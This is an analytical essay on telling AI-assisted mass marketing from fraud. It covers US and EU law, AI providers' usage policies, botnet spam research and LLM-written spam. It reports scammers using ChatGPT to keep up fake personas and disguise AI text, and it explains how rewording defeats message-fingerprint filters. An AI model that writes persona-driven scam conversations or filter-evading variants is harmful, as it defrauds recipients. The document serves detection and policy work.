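# Telling mass-personalized marketing from fraud: what volume, personalization and automated conversation can show

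## How honest and fraudulent message campaigns are run

A message campaign is a set of messages that one operator sends to many recipients for one purpose. Examples include a shop's monthly newsletter, a round of sales emails to three thousand office managers, and a wave of texts from a criminal group posing as an investment firm. Businesses and swindlers ran campaigns by post and telephone long before email. Since about 2023, the writing has become cheaper because language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a separate message for each recipient and answer whoever replies. Both honest sellers and criminals now use them.

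Several kinds of organization have to tell fraudulent campaigns from honest ones. Mailbox providers such as Gmail decide what reaches the inbox, regulators decide whom to pursue, and AI providers (companies that offer a language model to the public or to developers) decide which bulk-writing jobs their models may do. All of them need to know which feature, if any, separates the two kinds of campaign and can be observed without knowing what the sender intends.

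Fraud, or a scam, means deceiving people in order to take money, property or access from them. Phishing is fraud that uses messages impersonating a trusted party, such as a bank or an employer, to obtain credentials, money or access. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing. Spam means unwanted bulk messages, many of which are honest offers. Fraud can also happen without spam, since the victim of a romance scam may look forward to every message.

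### Who sends in bulk

The least controversial bulk senders practise permission-based marketing, which means sending newsletters, sale announcements or loyalty offers to people who agreed to receive them. Even this mail annoys some subscribers. Mail engineers use "graymail" for lawful bulk mail that some recipients want and others call spam.

Cold outreach is sales messages sent to people who have had no contact with the sender. Much of it is sent by businesses to other businesses. Recruiters, charities and political campaigns also write to strangers to promote a job, a cause or a candidate.

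Customer-service systems send receipts, delivery notices and answers to questions about bills. The answers often come from a conversational agent, which is software that conducts a written or spoken exchange by itself. Anthropic (2026) lists automated support for payment and billing problems among developers' common uses of its model, Claude. All these senders use personalization, which means changing a message according to facts about its recipient. The changes range from adding a first name to writing a fully individual text.

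### From contact list to payment

Whoever runs it, a campaign passes through much the same stages.

| Stage | Subscriber newsletter | Cold sales campaign | Customer-service system | Scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | People who signed up | Bought or compiled business contacts | Existing customers | Phone numbers, dating and social media profiles, people who answer ads |
| Choice of targets | Interests, past purchases | Job title, company size, recent news | Whoever has a query | Money and susceptibility |
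| Drafting | One text, with names or offers filled in | A template or an individual text | A reply that draws on the customer's record | A script or an individual text, often in an invented person's name |
| Sending | Regular schedule | Slow build-up from new addresses | One answer per query | Bulk texts, or many accounts at once |
| Follow-up | The next issue | A few reminders | A status notice or survey | Urgent reminders, or daily contact for weeks |
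| Replies | Few | Junior staff or software, then a salesperson | Software, then staff for hard cases | Junior staff or software, then a senior operator |
| Payment | Shop checkout | Contract and invoice | A bill or refund, if anything | Deposit, fee or fine, with nothing in return |

Interviews with insiders and reports from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how scams work from the inside. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, in which a scammer befriends or courts a target for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most were low-level workers, and most of those workers were survivors of human trafficking. OpenAI publishes accounts of the scam networks it bans. Its *Scam operations* (2025) divides the usual scam into a "ping" (cold outreach), a "zing" (working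 up enthusiasm or panic) and a "sting" (taking money or information). With milder words for the second and third steps, this sequence could also describe an ordinary sales campaign.

The newsletter's contact list sets it apart because its readers signed up, but the proof of that is in the sender's records, not in the message. Cold sellers and scammers both start with a large number of people and narrow them down. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, used AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to contact its own neglected sales leads. Salesforce's *State of Sales* (2026) reports that in four months the agents contacted 130,000 leads and created 3,200 sales opportunities, or about one for every forty leads. A list of strangers would probably have done worse.

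Romance-baiting crews screen targets in the same way. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Long conversations take labor, so business sellers likewise ask early about budget and job title. The crews also screen for loneliness, which has no counterpart in legitimate sales. However, that criterion is in the crew's instructions, and a recipient could not detect it from the opening text.

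Honest marketers and scammers use language models for nearly identical jobs when drafting messages. *AI in B2B sales*, from the software vendor HubSpot, lists first drafts of emails to prospects among salespeople's main uses of AI. OpenAI found that scammers mostly asked for translations, messages and social media posts. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), AI wrote phishing emails from people's public social media data, and participants found them much like ordinary inbox mail. Both groups also try to hide their use of AI. Entrepreneur's *How to Keep Your Emails From Looking Like Spam* advises honest senders to keep the polished AI voice out of their emails, and OpenAI caught Cambodian scammers telling ChatGPT to remove em dashes. A Nigerian scam operation had the model check its advertisements against a platform's terms of service, as a careful advertiser would.

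Cold sellers take some care over how they send email. KRDO's *5 email deliverability mistakes killing your cold outreach*, produced by the sales-software vendor Apollo.io, recommends buying an internet domain at least 90 days before using it and setting up sender authentication, the technical checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that a message really comes from the domain it names. Volume should then rise gradually, say from 20 to 30 to 40 emails a day over three weeks, because a jump from 20 to 160 overnight looks suspicious to mailbox providers. A working unsubscribe link also helps, because people who cannot leave a list raise the complaint rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients report as spam.

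A scammer with a domain and some patience can do all of this, but many don't bother. One Cambodian network sent bulk texts to US phone numbers, and workers in the compounds set up social media profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. A bought identity distinguishes these campaigns from honest ones, if anyone can detect it. Using many new domains is weaker evidence, because honest sellers are also commonly advised to buy dozens and rotate through them, though Apollo.io's article warns against it.

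Honest and fraudulent campaigns are most clearly alike in how they handle replies. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, with scripts and quotas, though this figure may not hold elsewhere. Once a victim trusted them, they passed the case to managers, who took the money. Sales departments divide the work at the same point, with junior representatives or software finding and sorting leads before a salesperson closes the deal. Some scammers pasted a target's latest message into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as their invented persona. Customer-service agents also answer messages in an assigned character, many times an hour. The customer usually writes first in customer service, but this doesn't reliably distinguish it from fraud, because scammers also buy advertisements and wait for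 people to answer them.

After payment, the accounting firm or the shop delivers something and the scammer does not, but this difference can take a while to show. One survivor said that a copy of a trading website costs a little over $200. Victims who put in money see small gains at first and can often make real withdrawals, which reassures a cautious person testing the platform. The invented fees and frozen accounts come later. The network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) moved faster. It told targets to pay activation fees, fictitious fines or deposits to unlock rewards, and to send screenshots of the transfers as proof.

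### Two messages, one of them a fraud

Consider two invented emails to the owners of small businesses.

> Hi Dana, I saw that Marsh Lane Bakery opened a second shop in March. Two tills and one bookkeeper usually means a late night at the end of the month. Tallybrook matches your card takings to your invoices every evening, and the first 30 days are free. You can connect your bank account through the link below, or I can show you on a call this Thursday. If this isn't for you, reply "stop" and I won't write again. Owen Pryce, Tallybrook

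> Hi Martin, I saw that Fenwick Cycles added a repair workshop in April. Two kinds of income and one bookkeeper usually means a late night at the end of the month. Countwell matches your card takings to your invoices every evening, and the first 30 days are free. You can connect your bank account through the link below, or I can show you on a call this Thursday. If this isn't for you, reply "stop" and I won't write again. Helen Marsh, Countwell

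Suppose Tallybrook is a registered company with working software and four hundred customers, and its link leads to a licensed service that can read a bank account but cannot move money. Suppose also that Countwell has no software, Helen Marsh does not exist, and the link leads to a copy of a bank's login page that collects passwords. Each of these facts is decisive, but none of them is in the emails, and the wording of both emails could stay the same if the two companies' circumstances were swapped.

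This pair of messages was constructed to be as hard as possible to tell apart. The text of real scams often contains signs of fraud. OpenAI described a network of fake employers that offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charged under $10 for a thousand. The network it banned in 2026 promised guaranteed returns and told targets to keep the conversations secret. The example therefore proves only that a fraudulent message can match an honest one word for word. How often scammers manage this, or need to, would take data to establish. The experience of Entrepreneur's contributor, who writes advice on honest email, suggests that telling the two apart is difficult. The contributor regularly receives sales messages that may well be legitimate but cannot tell whether they are.

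### How many businesses use AI for outreach

Government surveys give the soundest figures on how many firms use AI in marketing, and the figures are modest. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 52% of those used it in sales and marketing, or about 9% of all firms. Workers' most common use of generative AI was writing or editing, at 85%. By 3 May 2026 the national rate of AI use was 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

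European numbers are similar. In 2025, 20.0% of EU companies used AI and about 9% used it to generate text, speech or code, according to official statistics in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found that 5.4% of enterprises used AI for marketing or sales.

"Sales and marketing" includes more than outreach. A firm that uses AI only to design posters also counts, so the share of US firms that write or send outreach with AI is probably below 9%. It could be higher if many employees draft sales emails with AI on their own initiative, and Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in some firms that had not adopted it.

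Vendors report far higher figures than the government does. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, surveyed 4,050 sales professionals in 22 countries in August and September 2025 and found that 54% of sales teams used agents. Of those teams, 34% used them for prospecting, the search for and first approach to possible customers, which is about 18% of all the teams. Futurum Group's *AI Agents Take Center Stage* repeats the survey's broadest figure, that 87% of teams use AI of some kind for tasks such as prospecting, forecasting and email drafting. Salesforce's own announcement gives the 54% as the share of *sellers* who say they have used agents, which is a different claim. Part of the gap between vendor and government figures comes from whom they asked. Salesforce's respondents all work in sales, at companies with more than 20 employees, while the Census Bureau's sample includes the smallest employers.

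Figures from sources further removed from the data are less reliable and deserve little weight. KampaignLab's marketing blog post *AI Agents Are Doing Outreach* (2026) reports that 41% of large companies' business-to-business sales teams run an AI sales agent, up from 12% a year earlier, but cites only "reporting from early 2026". Digital Applied's *AI SDR Statistics 2026* combines the Salesforce survey with benchmarks from several other vendors.

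AI providers' own logs avoid the problem with surveys, though each covers only one company's customers. Sales and outreach automation, which includes researching leads and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of Anthropic's developer traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that email drafts were the main output of 7% of work conversations with Claude. Drafting messages is also one of the larger uses of ChatGPT among its business customers, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that 95% of sellers' research will begin with AI by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2024.

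These sources count firms, teams or requests, not messages. But the United States has millions of employers, so even the low estimate of a few percent would mean that a very large number of honest businesses use AI in ways that scammers also do.

### What would count as separating them

Suppose a mailbox provider has a rule that flags every campaign with a certain feature as fraud. A false positive is an honest message, sender or account that the rule flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent. If the rule flags 100 accounts and 30 belong to scammers, its precision is 30%. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are fraudulent. When the base rate is low, a rule with a small false-positive rate can still flag more honest senders than scammers.

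A confound here is an honest activity that produces the same measurable pattern as fraud. Cold outreach is the most likely confound for almost any sign of a scam. A feature that only picks out bulk mail may seem to detect scams well when researchers compare scams with letters between colleagues. Comparing scams with Tallybrook's messages is a harder and fairer test.

The available evidence also depends on the observer. A mailbox provider can measure volume, authentication and complaints. An AI provider can see the drafting requests, and sometimes the targets' replies, but usually cannot tell whether anyone sent the message. A bank can see the payment and perhaps nothing else. The two accounting offers differ most plainly in what happens after Dana or Martin clicks the link, which neither the mailbox provider nor the AI provider is well placed to observe.

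## What laws and AI providers' rules prohibit

People may object to a bulk email because the sender deceived them, contacted them without permission, or sent the same offer to far too many people. The word "spam" is used for all three, and they often happen together, but each can also happen alone. A romance scam may deceive a single victim. Tallybrook, the invented accounting company that wrote to the baker Dana, told the truth but had no permission to write. A bank that truthfully tells two million customers about a new fee, with their permission, is only sending in bulk. US law treats the deception as fraud, and EU law restricts contact without permission even when the message is true. None of the laws described here prohibits sending a large number of messages as such.

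### Wire fraud needs a lie, not a crowd

The main U.S. federal law against fraud by email, text or telephone is the wire fraud statute, section 1343 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. According to the Supreme Court in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the defendant must devise, or intend to devise, a scheme to obtain money or property by false or fraudulent pretenses, representations or promises. The defendant must also send a communication across state or national borders to carry out the scheme.

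Appeals courts count the elements of wire fraud differently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. 1343—Elements of Wire Fraud*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, cites one court that lists four, another that lists three and several that list two. The lists have much the same content. They include a scheme to defraud and an interstate communication that furthers it, and some list the intent to defraud separately.

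No version of the offense requires a minimum number of messages. Countwell, Tallybrook's fraudulent counterpart, sent the bicycle dealer Martin a link to a copy of a bank's login page. That one email could support a conviction if prosecutors could prove that Countwell intended to use the password for fraud. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. Sending the email to 10,000 shop owners would create more victims and more evidence. Tallybrook's truthful offer would not be fraud even if it went to that many people.

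Legally, people can commit fraud even if they deliver the work they were paid for. Stamatios Kousisis and the painting company he helped manage won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required them to use a disadvantaged business, and they promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. The painting met expectations, and the company made more than $20 million in gross profit. The Supreme Court still upheld the fraud convictions because the contractors had lied to get the money, whether or not they meant to cause the state a loss.

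A working product is therefore no defense. Suppose Tallybrook's software did everything its email promised, but the email also falsely claimed that the tax authority required every bakery to use it. If Dana signed up for that reason, Tallybrook's owner could face a fraud charge. Ordinary sales talk is not fraud because the falsehood has to be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the other side's decision. The Court called this requirement demanding but left the exact standard open because Kousisis had not disputed materiality. Even a judge with all the facts will therefore find some exaggerated marketing hard to classify, and mailbox and AI providers have far fewer facts.

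### Unsolicited email in the United States

Congress regulated unwanted email separately, in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, now in the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). The Act lets businesses email advertising to strangers without asking first. It covers any email whose main purpose is to promote a product or service, even a single one. Receipts, account statements, recall notices and similar service messages are exempt from most of the Act, but not from its ban on false sender information. Other US rules, which are generally stricter, cover marketing calls and texts.

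An advertising email must have truthful header information (the record of who sent it and by what route) and a subject line that would not mislead a reasonable reader about the contents. It must also be clearly identifiable as an advertisement unless the recipient agreed to receive it. It must include a valid postal address and a way to opt out of further mail that works for at least 30 days after sending. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out request. A sender may therefore email strangers without their consent until they opt out.

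Tallybrook's honest email is unlawful under these rules because it omits the company's postal address, although it offers Dana a way to opt out. Countwell's email also lacks an address, but Countwell could easily add a fake one. Whether an email appears to comply with CAN-SPAM is therefore weak evidence of whether it is fraudulent.

The Act does take volume into account in setting damages. A state that sues can claim up to $250 for each unlawful message. For 10,000 emails without a postal address, that comes to $2.5 million, which the Act caps at $2 million. A court can triple the award if the sender broke the law willfully and knowingly. The state would first have to show a pattern of violations and, to get damages, that the sender knew or should have known about them. Similarly, guessing addresses by computer, or harvesting them from websites that promise not to share them, makes the offense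 worse only if the email is already unlawful.

### The crime that counts messages

CAN-SPAM also created a criminal offense, section 1037 of the federal criminal code, which applies only to someone who sends "multiple" commercial emails. *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* defines that word with the same numbers in the U.S. Code's 2011 text and FindLaw's 2024 text. Exceeding a second set of numbers raises the maximum sentence from one year in prison to three.

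| | In 24 hours | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple" messages | More than 100 | More than 1,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Longer maximum sentence | More than 2,500 | More than 25,000 | More than 250,000 |

The figures in the first row are low. Even Apollo.io's cautious forty emails a day adds up to about 10,400 over a year of working days. A single salesperson could pass the annual figure. (Mailbox providers set volume thresholds of their own, but those aren't law.)

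Passing the figure is no crime by itself. The sender must also knowingly do one of these things, or conspire to:

- break into a computer and send the messages from it;
- relay them through a computer in order to deceive recipients or internet providers about their origin;
- materially falsify the header information;
- register five or more accounts, or two or more domain names, under a false identity and send from them;
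- falsely claim to be the registered holder of five or more internet addresses and send from those.

All of these concern how the email is sent, not what it sells. Someone who advertises genuine watches at a fair price under forged headers commits this crime. A swindler who sends 50 emails a year from an honestly registered domain does not, although wire fraud would still apply. Section 1037 permits cold sellers to rotate through dozens of domains registered under their real names, but the item on domain names covers those who register as few as two under a false identity.

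### Consent in the European Union

Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002 and amended in 2009, allows marketing email only to people who have agreed to it beforehand, with an exception for existing customers. A business that obtained an address while making a sale may use it to advertise its own similar products, as long as it offers a free and easy way to refuse, both when it collects the address and in every message. Under this exception, a bicycle shop can email last year's buyers about this year's bicycles, but it can't buy a list of other cyclists and email them without their prior agreement.

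The consent rule protects individuals, and member states decide how far to extend it to companies. Germany also requires consent for marketing email to businesses. France lets sellers email people at work without consent about things relevant to their jobs, provided the recipients know this may happen and can object. The Tallybrook email, with a postal address added, could be lawful in Ohio, probably lawful in Paris and unlawful in Berlin. An AI provider that sees only the draft could not tell whether sending it is lawful, because that depends on where the recipient is and whether they agreed to receive it.

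Like CAN-SPAM, the consent rule has no minimum number of messages, so one email can break it. But the rule protects privacy, and the directive deals with concealed senders in a separate paragraph. An honest seller can break the consent rule, and a swindler might appear to comply with it if the victim signed up for a fake investment newsletter.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

AI providers' rules are conditions of service, so they can forbid things that the law allows. Their rules on bulk mail are also much shorter than the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, has a section on "Fraudulent, Abusive, or Predatory Practices". One item forbids users to "promote or facilitate the generation or distribution of spam", and the next covers fraud, scams, extortion and phishing. A later section, on abuse of Anthropic's own platform,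 bans automation for "spammy behavior". Anthropic does not define "spam" or "spammy behavior". Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) contained the same words about spam, also without a definition.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, group spam and fraud even more closely. A single item bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", in a list of uses that manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or interfere with their rights. OpenAI doesn't define spam either. The changes in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concern other subjects, such as training rival models and protecting children.

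An item can appear under either provider's heading without being fraud. Anthropic's heading joins its three adjectives with "or", so an item needs to fit only one of them, and the list below it includes plagiarism. OpenAI's list includes political campaigning, much of which deceives nobody.

The companies' guidance on AI agents gives more detail. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to "defraud, scam, spam, or mislead others" and gives examples such as phishing, fake storefronts, false reviews and concealing the role of AI. Every example involves deception, and none mentions volume. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) instead treats spam as a burden on whoever receives the messages. Its only example is spamming government services, emergency systems or crisis helplines, which it lists alongside attacks that overwhelm servers.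 Phishing and fraud appear under another heading. Neither company seems to have had an honest sales campaign in mind, though Anthropic describes its examples as non-exhaustive.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban the generation or distribution of "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers campaign emails and texts, including individualized messages, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. Campaign staff may still use the model for internal memos or for a speech that a human will deliver. OpenAI has not written a similar rule on volume for sales emails, which is some evidence that it accepts them. In its usage research, Anthropic likewise treats sales outreach as an ordinary business use.

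An honest seller could still break other rules. Anthropic requires agents that communicate with outside users to disclose that they are AI, and some laws require similar disclosure. If "Owen Pryce" is software that answers Dana's questions as if it were a person, Tallybrook breaks Anthropic's policy, however good its product is. Anthropic's guidance also forbids using agents for mass surveillance across websites in order to send communications. The wording doesn't make clear whether an agent that looks up recent news about 10,000 shops is conducting surveillance or just doing what a diligent salesperson does.

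### A request for 10,000 sales emails

Suppose Tallybrook asks a model for 10,000 individual emails to American shop owners who have never heard of it. The text is true, and each email has a postal address and a working opt-out, so the campaign would comply with CAN-SPAM. If Tallybrook sent all the emails within a month, the volume would be ten times the monthly figure in section 1037, but that wouldn't matter because Tallybrook has hidden nothing about who is sending them.

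Whether the request breaks the AI providers' rules depends on what they mean by "spam". If it means deceptive mail, as OpenAI's agent guidance suggests, Tallybrook may go ahead. If it means mail that breaks the law on unsolicited messages, Tallybrook may run the campaign in America but not in Germany. If it means unsolicited bulk mail, a common definition among people who run mail systems, the rules forbid the whole job and Tallybrook may write only to people who signed up. If it means bulk mail that the recipients don't want, nobody can know whether the campaign is spam until they have received it.

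After a definition, the best evidence is the contrast with the political rules and the companies' evident acceptance of sales work, which suggests the job is probably allowed. But Tallybrook has no written assurance, and a wrong guess could seriously hurt a company that has built its sales around one model. Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer it only suspects of a violation. OpenAI can also withdraw access, but lets users appeal. A real-time block is less serious, since Anthropic says it doesn't by itself indicate that the user broke the policy.

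A business writing to subscribers has a better case, and mentioning their consent in its request would help. But the provider usually can't check this, and Countwell could type the same thing. The closest either company comes to a rule about contact lists is in OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), which bar merchants from selling consumer lead lists through its shopping features. That rule doesn't apply to a user who already has a list and wants help writing to the people on it.

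### Whether unwanted mail belongs with fraud

Congress's findings in CAN-SPAM give only weak support for treating lawful but unwanted bulk mail as a kind of fraud. In 2003 Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial email made up over half of all email traffic, and found most of it fraudulent or deceptive in at least one respect. If that were still true, a provider that presumed unsolicited commercial email was fraudulent or deceptive would be right more often than wrong. But the finding is 23 years old, and a misleading subject line would have been enough to make a message count as deceptive. The finding also describes messages rather than senders, so a few prolific swindlers could have sent most of the mail even if most businesses that write to strangers were honest.

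Congress also listed burdens that don't depend on deception: storage costs, time spent deleting messages, and wanted mail lost among the rest. Someone who writes to 10,000 strangers takes a little attention from all of them to gain a few customers, and language models have made this cheaper. These burdens are a good reason to restrict bulk mail, but imposing them without people's consent doesn't make it fraud. In the same findings, Congress praised email's low cost and reach as an opportunity for commerce, which helps explain why it chose an opt-out rule over a ban.

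The better argument for one category is practical, because a broad rule lets an AI provider stop a suspicious job early without having to prove that anyone lied. Such a rule will also stop some of Countwell's jobs. US law has a loose precedent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces CAN-SPAM's duties, including the requirement to include a postal address, as if a breach were an unfair or deceptive practice.

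That argument supports banning both things, but not recording them as the same thing. If a provider logs every blocked sales campaign as fraud prevented, its fraud figures will be too high, and anyone who trains a detector on those records will train it to classify cold outreach as fraud. The two also call for different responses. Dana needs the emails to stop, which an opt-out or a sending limit can achieve. Martin needs his bank to lock the account before the money leaves, and someone to tell the other shop owners on Countwell's list. Anthropic's policy lists spam and fraud as separate items, which at least makes it easy to keep separate records. OpenAI's policy covers both in a single item, which would need to be divided first.

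## Sending volume as a signal

The law doesn't limit sending volume itself, but mail engineers have long treated high volume as a warning sign. This made sense when spammers sent nearly the same advertisement to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why volume once pointed to abuse

By 2008, spammers were sending their mail through botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had infected with malicious software. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, one of the best-known botnets, to measure what its spam earned. Storm's operators sent orders to the infected computers through relay machines. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in some of the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

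The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days the researchers saw instructions to send 347,590,389 emails. About 83 million reached a mail server, and 10,522 led to a visit to the copied pharmacy. There, 28 people tried to buy products totaling $2,731.88, which is about one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails. The copied site showed an error message at checkout, so the researchers could only count clicks on the checkout button, and some of those people might not have paid.

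A business like this would lose money if it paid normal prices for delivery. Sending a thousand advertisements by post cost at least $250 at the time, and about 2% of recipients responded. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million emails. Even at that price, the pharmacy campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what it took in. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the campaign made money only because Storm's owners ran it themselves, on computers that cost them nothing.

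High volume was therefore good evidence of abuse. A sender who pays for delivery and wants to keep customers' goodwill stops long before 300 million emails, but for someone using hijacked computers, another million could only add to income. Suspicion was also reasonable because spam was so common. *Spamcraft*, by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, cited reports that it made up more than 90% of all email.

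Even then, volume was better evidence of spam than of fraud. We can't tell from the study whether the real pharmacy delivered its pills. Another Storm campaign was plainly deceptive, because it promised an electronic postcard but offered a program that would have added the recipient's computer to the botnet. That campaign sent about 84 million emails in the week the researchers observed it, a quarter of the pharmacy campaign's total. Both campaigns were enormous, and their size doesn't show which one was deceptive. The researchers also warned strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

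### Counting messages per sender

The simplest way to measure volume is to count each sender's messages over some period. This requires deciding what counts as a sender (an email address, a domain, a computer or a customer account), how long the period lasts and how many messages are too many. The limit can be fixed, such as 5,000 a day, which picks out large senders. It can also depend on the sender's history, such as ten times last month's daily average, which picks out senders whose volume has risen sharply, perhaps because a criminal has taken over an honest account.

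Storm's operators kept the count per computer low by spreading their email over many machines. The pharmacy campaign used 31,348 infected machines, so the average machine received orders for about 11,000 emails over the 26 days. Only 3.17% of the addresses on Storm's lists were at Gmail, or about 350 per machine. These averages may be too low, because the machines may also have taken orders through relays that the researchers didn't run. Spammers had once used a few servers of their own, but they moved to botnets after mail operators began to block those servers, as Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues explain in *On the Spam Campaign Trail*.

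### Matching messages across recipients

A campaign's messages may match even when they come from thousands of senders. Software can find matches by computing a fingerprint, a short code, from each message's text. If 40,000 people receive messages with the same fingerprint, the messages almost certainly belong to one campaign, however many machines sent them.

Fingerprints can be exact or tolerant. An exact one changes completely when a single letter changes. A tolerant method splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words, and calculates how many of the runs two texts have in common. Suppose that Countwell, the fraudulent accounting company, sends these sentences to three shop owners:

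| Version | Sentence | Three-word runs | Runs shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countwell matches your card takings to your invoices every evening. | 8 | |
| B | Countwell matches your card takings to your invoices every night. | 8 | 7 |
| C | Each night, Countwell checks what customers paid by card against the bills you sent. | 12 | 0 |

A and B differ by only one word, but their exact fingerprints have nothing in common. The tolerant method finds nine different runs in A and B together, and they share seven, so the overlap is 78%. A filter that groups messages with an overlap above 50% would put A and B together. It would miss C, although C clearly makes the same offer. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help, because A and C have no runs in common. Software can compare the meanings of messages instead, but that would also group Tallybrook's honest emails with these three, because they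 make the same offer.

Storm's operators already varied their messages, though crudely. They wrote templates with gaps, and each infected machine filled the gaps from lists of names, subject lines and links, so no two recipients got quite the same email. Kreibich and colleagues recorded 172,498 templates, about 22,000 of them distinct. That was far more than the number of campaigns, which they took as a sign that the spammers kept adjusting the text to get past filters. But the wording between the gaps was the same for everyone who got a given template, and some lists were short. One list of subject lines, which included "Best job for you", had six entries on average.

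A language model can also reword the text between the gaps, and it produces version C as easily as version B. Some criminals have left evidence of asking for such rewording. *Scam Sites at Scale*, by the security company Netcraft, describes phishing emails from 2024 that claimed to link to the recipient's family photos and contained the line "Certainly! Here are 50 more phrases for a family photo". Netcraft suspects that the criminals had used ChatGPT to write the text and pasted in its reply by mistake.

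Filters can also match other parts of a message, such as an attached file or a web address, but attackers now vary these too. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026), security teams see thousands of these identifiers that attackers use only once, so lists of known bad ones are less useful than before. Some messages have no file or link. Attacks that only tried to start a conversation made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

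Fingerprinting therefore works best on honest newsletters, because a shop that sends the same newsletter to 50,000 subscribers produces that many nearly perfect matches. The email service Mailgun quotes Marcel Becker, a product director at Yahoo, as saying that anyone who sends the same email to a lot of people is a bulk sender. Taken literally, that definition covers the shop but not Countwell, if Countwell has a model write each email separately.

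### How much spam language models write

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how common such emails have become. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email security, analyzed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025.

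Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so the team estimated how often its detectors mistook human writing for AI text by running them on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People wrote almost all email then, so a detector that attributed one of these emails to a model was almost certainly wrong. As a hypothetical example, if a detector flags 1% of the old emails and 30% of those from a later month, about one percentage point of the 30 is likely to be error, and the rest needs another explanation. Detectors can also miss AI text, so the team tested them on emails it had generated with models.

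All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, the team estimated that models had written at least 51% of spam by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender typically asks a senior employee, such as the chief financial officer, to make a wire transfer.

These percentages describe mail that Barracuda had collected as unsolicited or malicious, most of it sent to countries where English is widely spoken. If AI-written spam gets past filters more often, its share of the spam that reached inboxes was higher. The calibration could make the percentages too high if people's own writing has changed since 2022, for instance by becoming more like a chatbot's. The figures are 20 months old, and models have become much cheaper since. I expect AI's share of spam has risen, but the study can't show that.

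The study also has no comparison group of honest marketing. Many honest businesses use models to write sales emails, so a mailbox provider can't use the 51% figure to work out how much more suspicious an AI-written email is than any other.

The researchers also found spam emails that seemed to be reworded versions of one another. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* shows two of them with the differences marked. It compares the rewording to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement to see which gets more clicks. Barracuda believes that attackers are looking for the wording that best evades filters and attracts clicks, but it inferred this from the texts, since the researchers couldn't watch anyone choose between versions. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao says that attackers mainly want to evade filters and remove errors.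 In Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao mentions only the better writing. Rewording makes fingerprints less reliable whatever the motive, though a tolerant fingerprint may still match versions that differ in only a few phrases.

The lower figure for business email compromise would make sense if part of the attraction is being able to produce many versions of a message, because a criminal who writes to one finance director needs only one.

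### What happens at 5,000 messages a day

The large mailbox providers count messages to decide which senders must follow stricter rules. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up all mail from the same primary domain, so a shop can't stay under the threshold by sending half its newsletters from a subdomain. A sender that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

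Microsoft sets the same number for Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* counts messages with the same domain in the "From" address, and its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* specifies that the limit is per day. Yahoo's *FAQs* define a bulk sender as one with "a significant volume of mail" and decline to specify a number. Yahoo still had not given one by August 2026, according to Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*.

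| Provider | Who is a bulk sender | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
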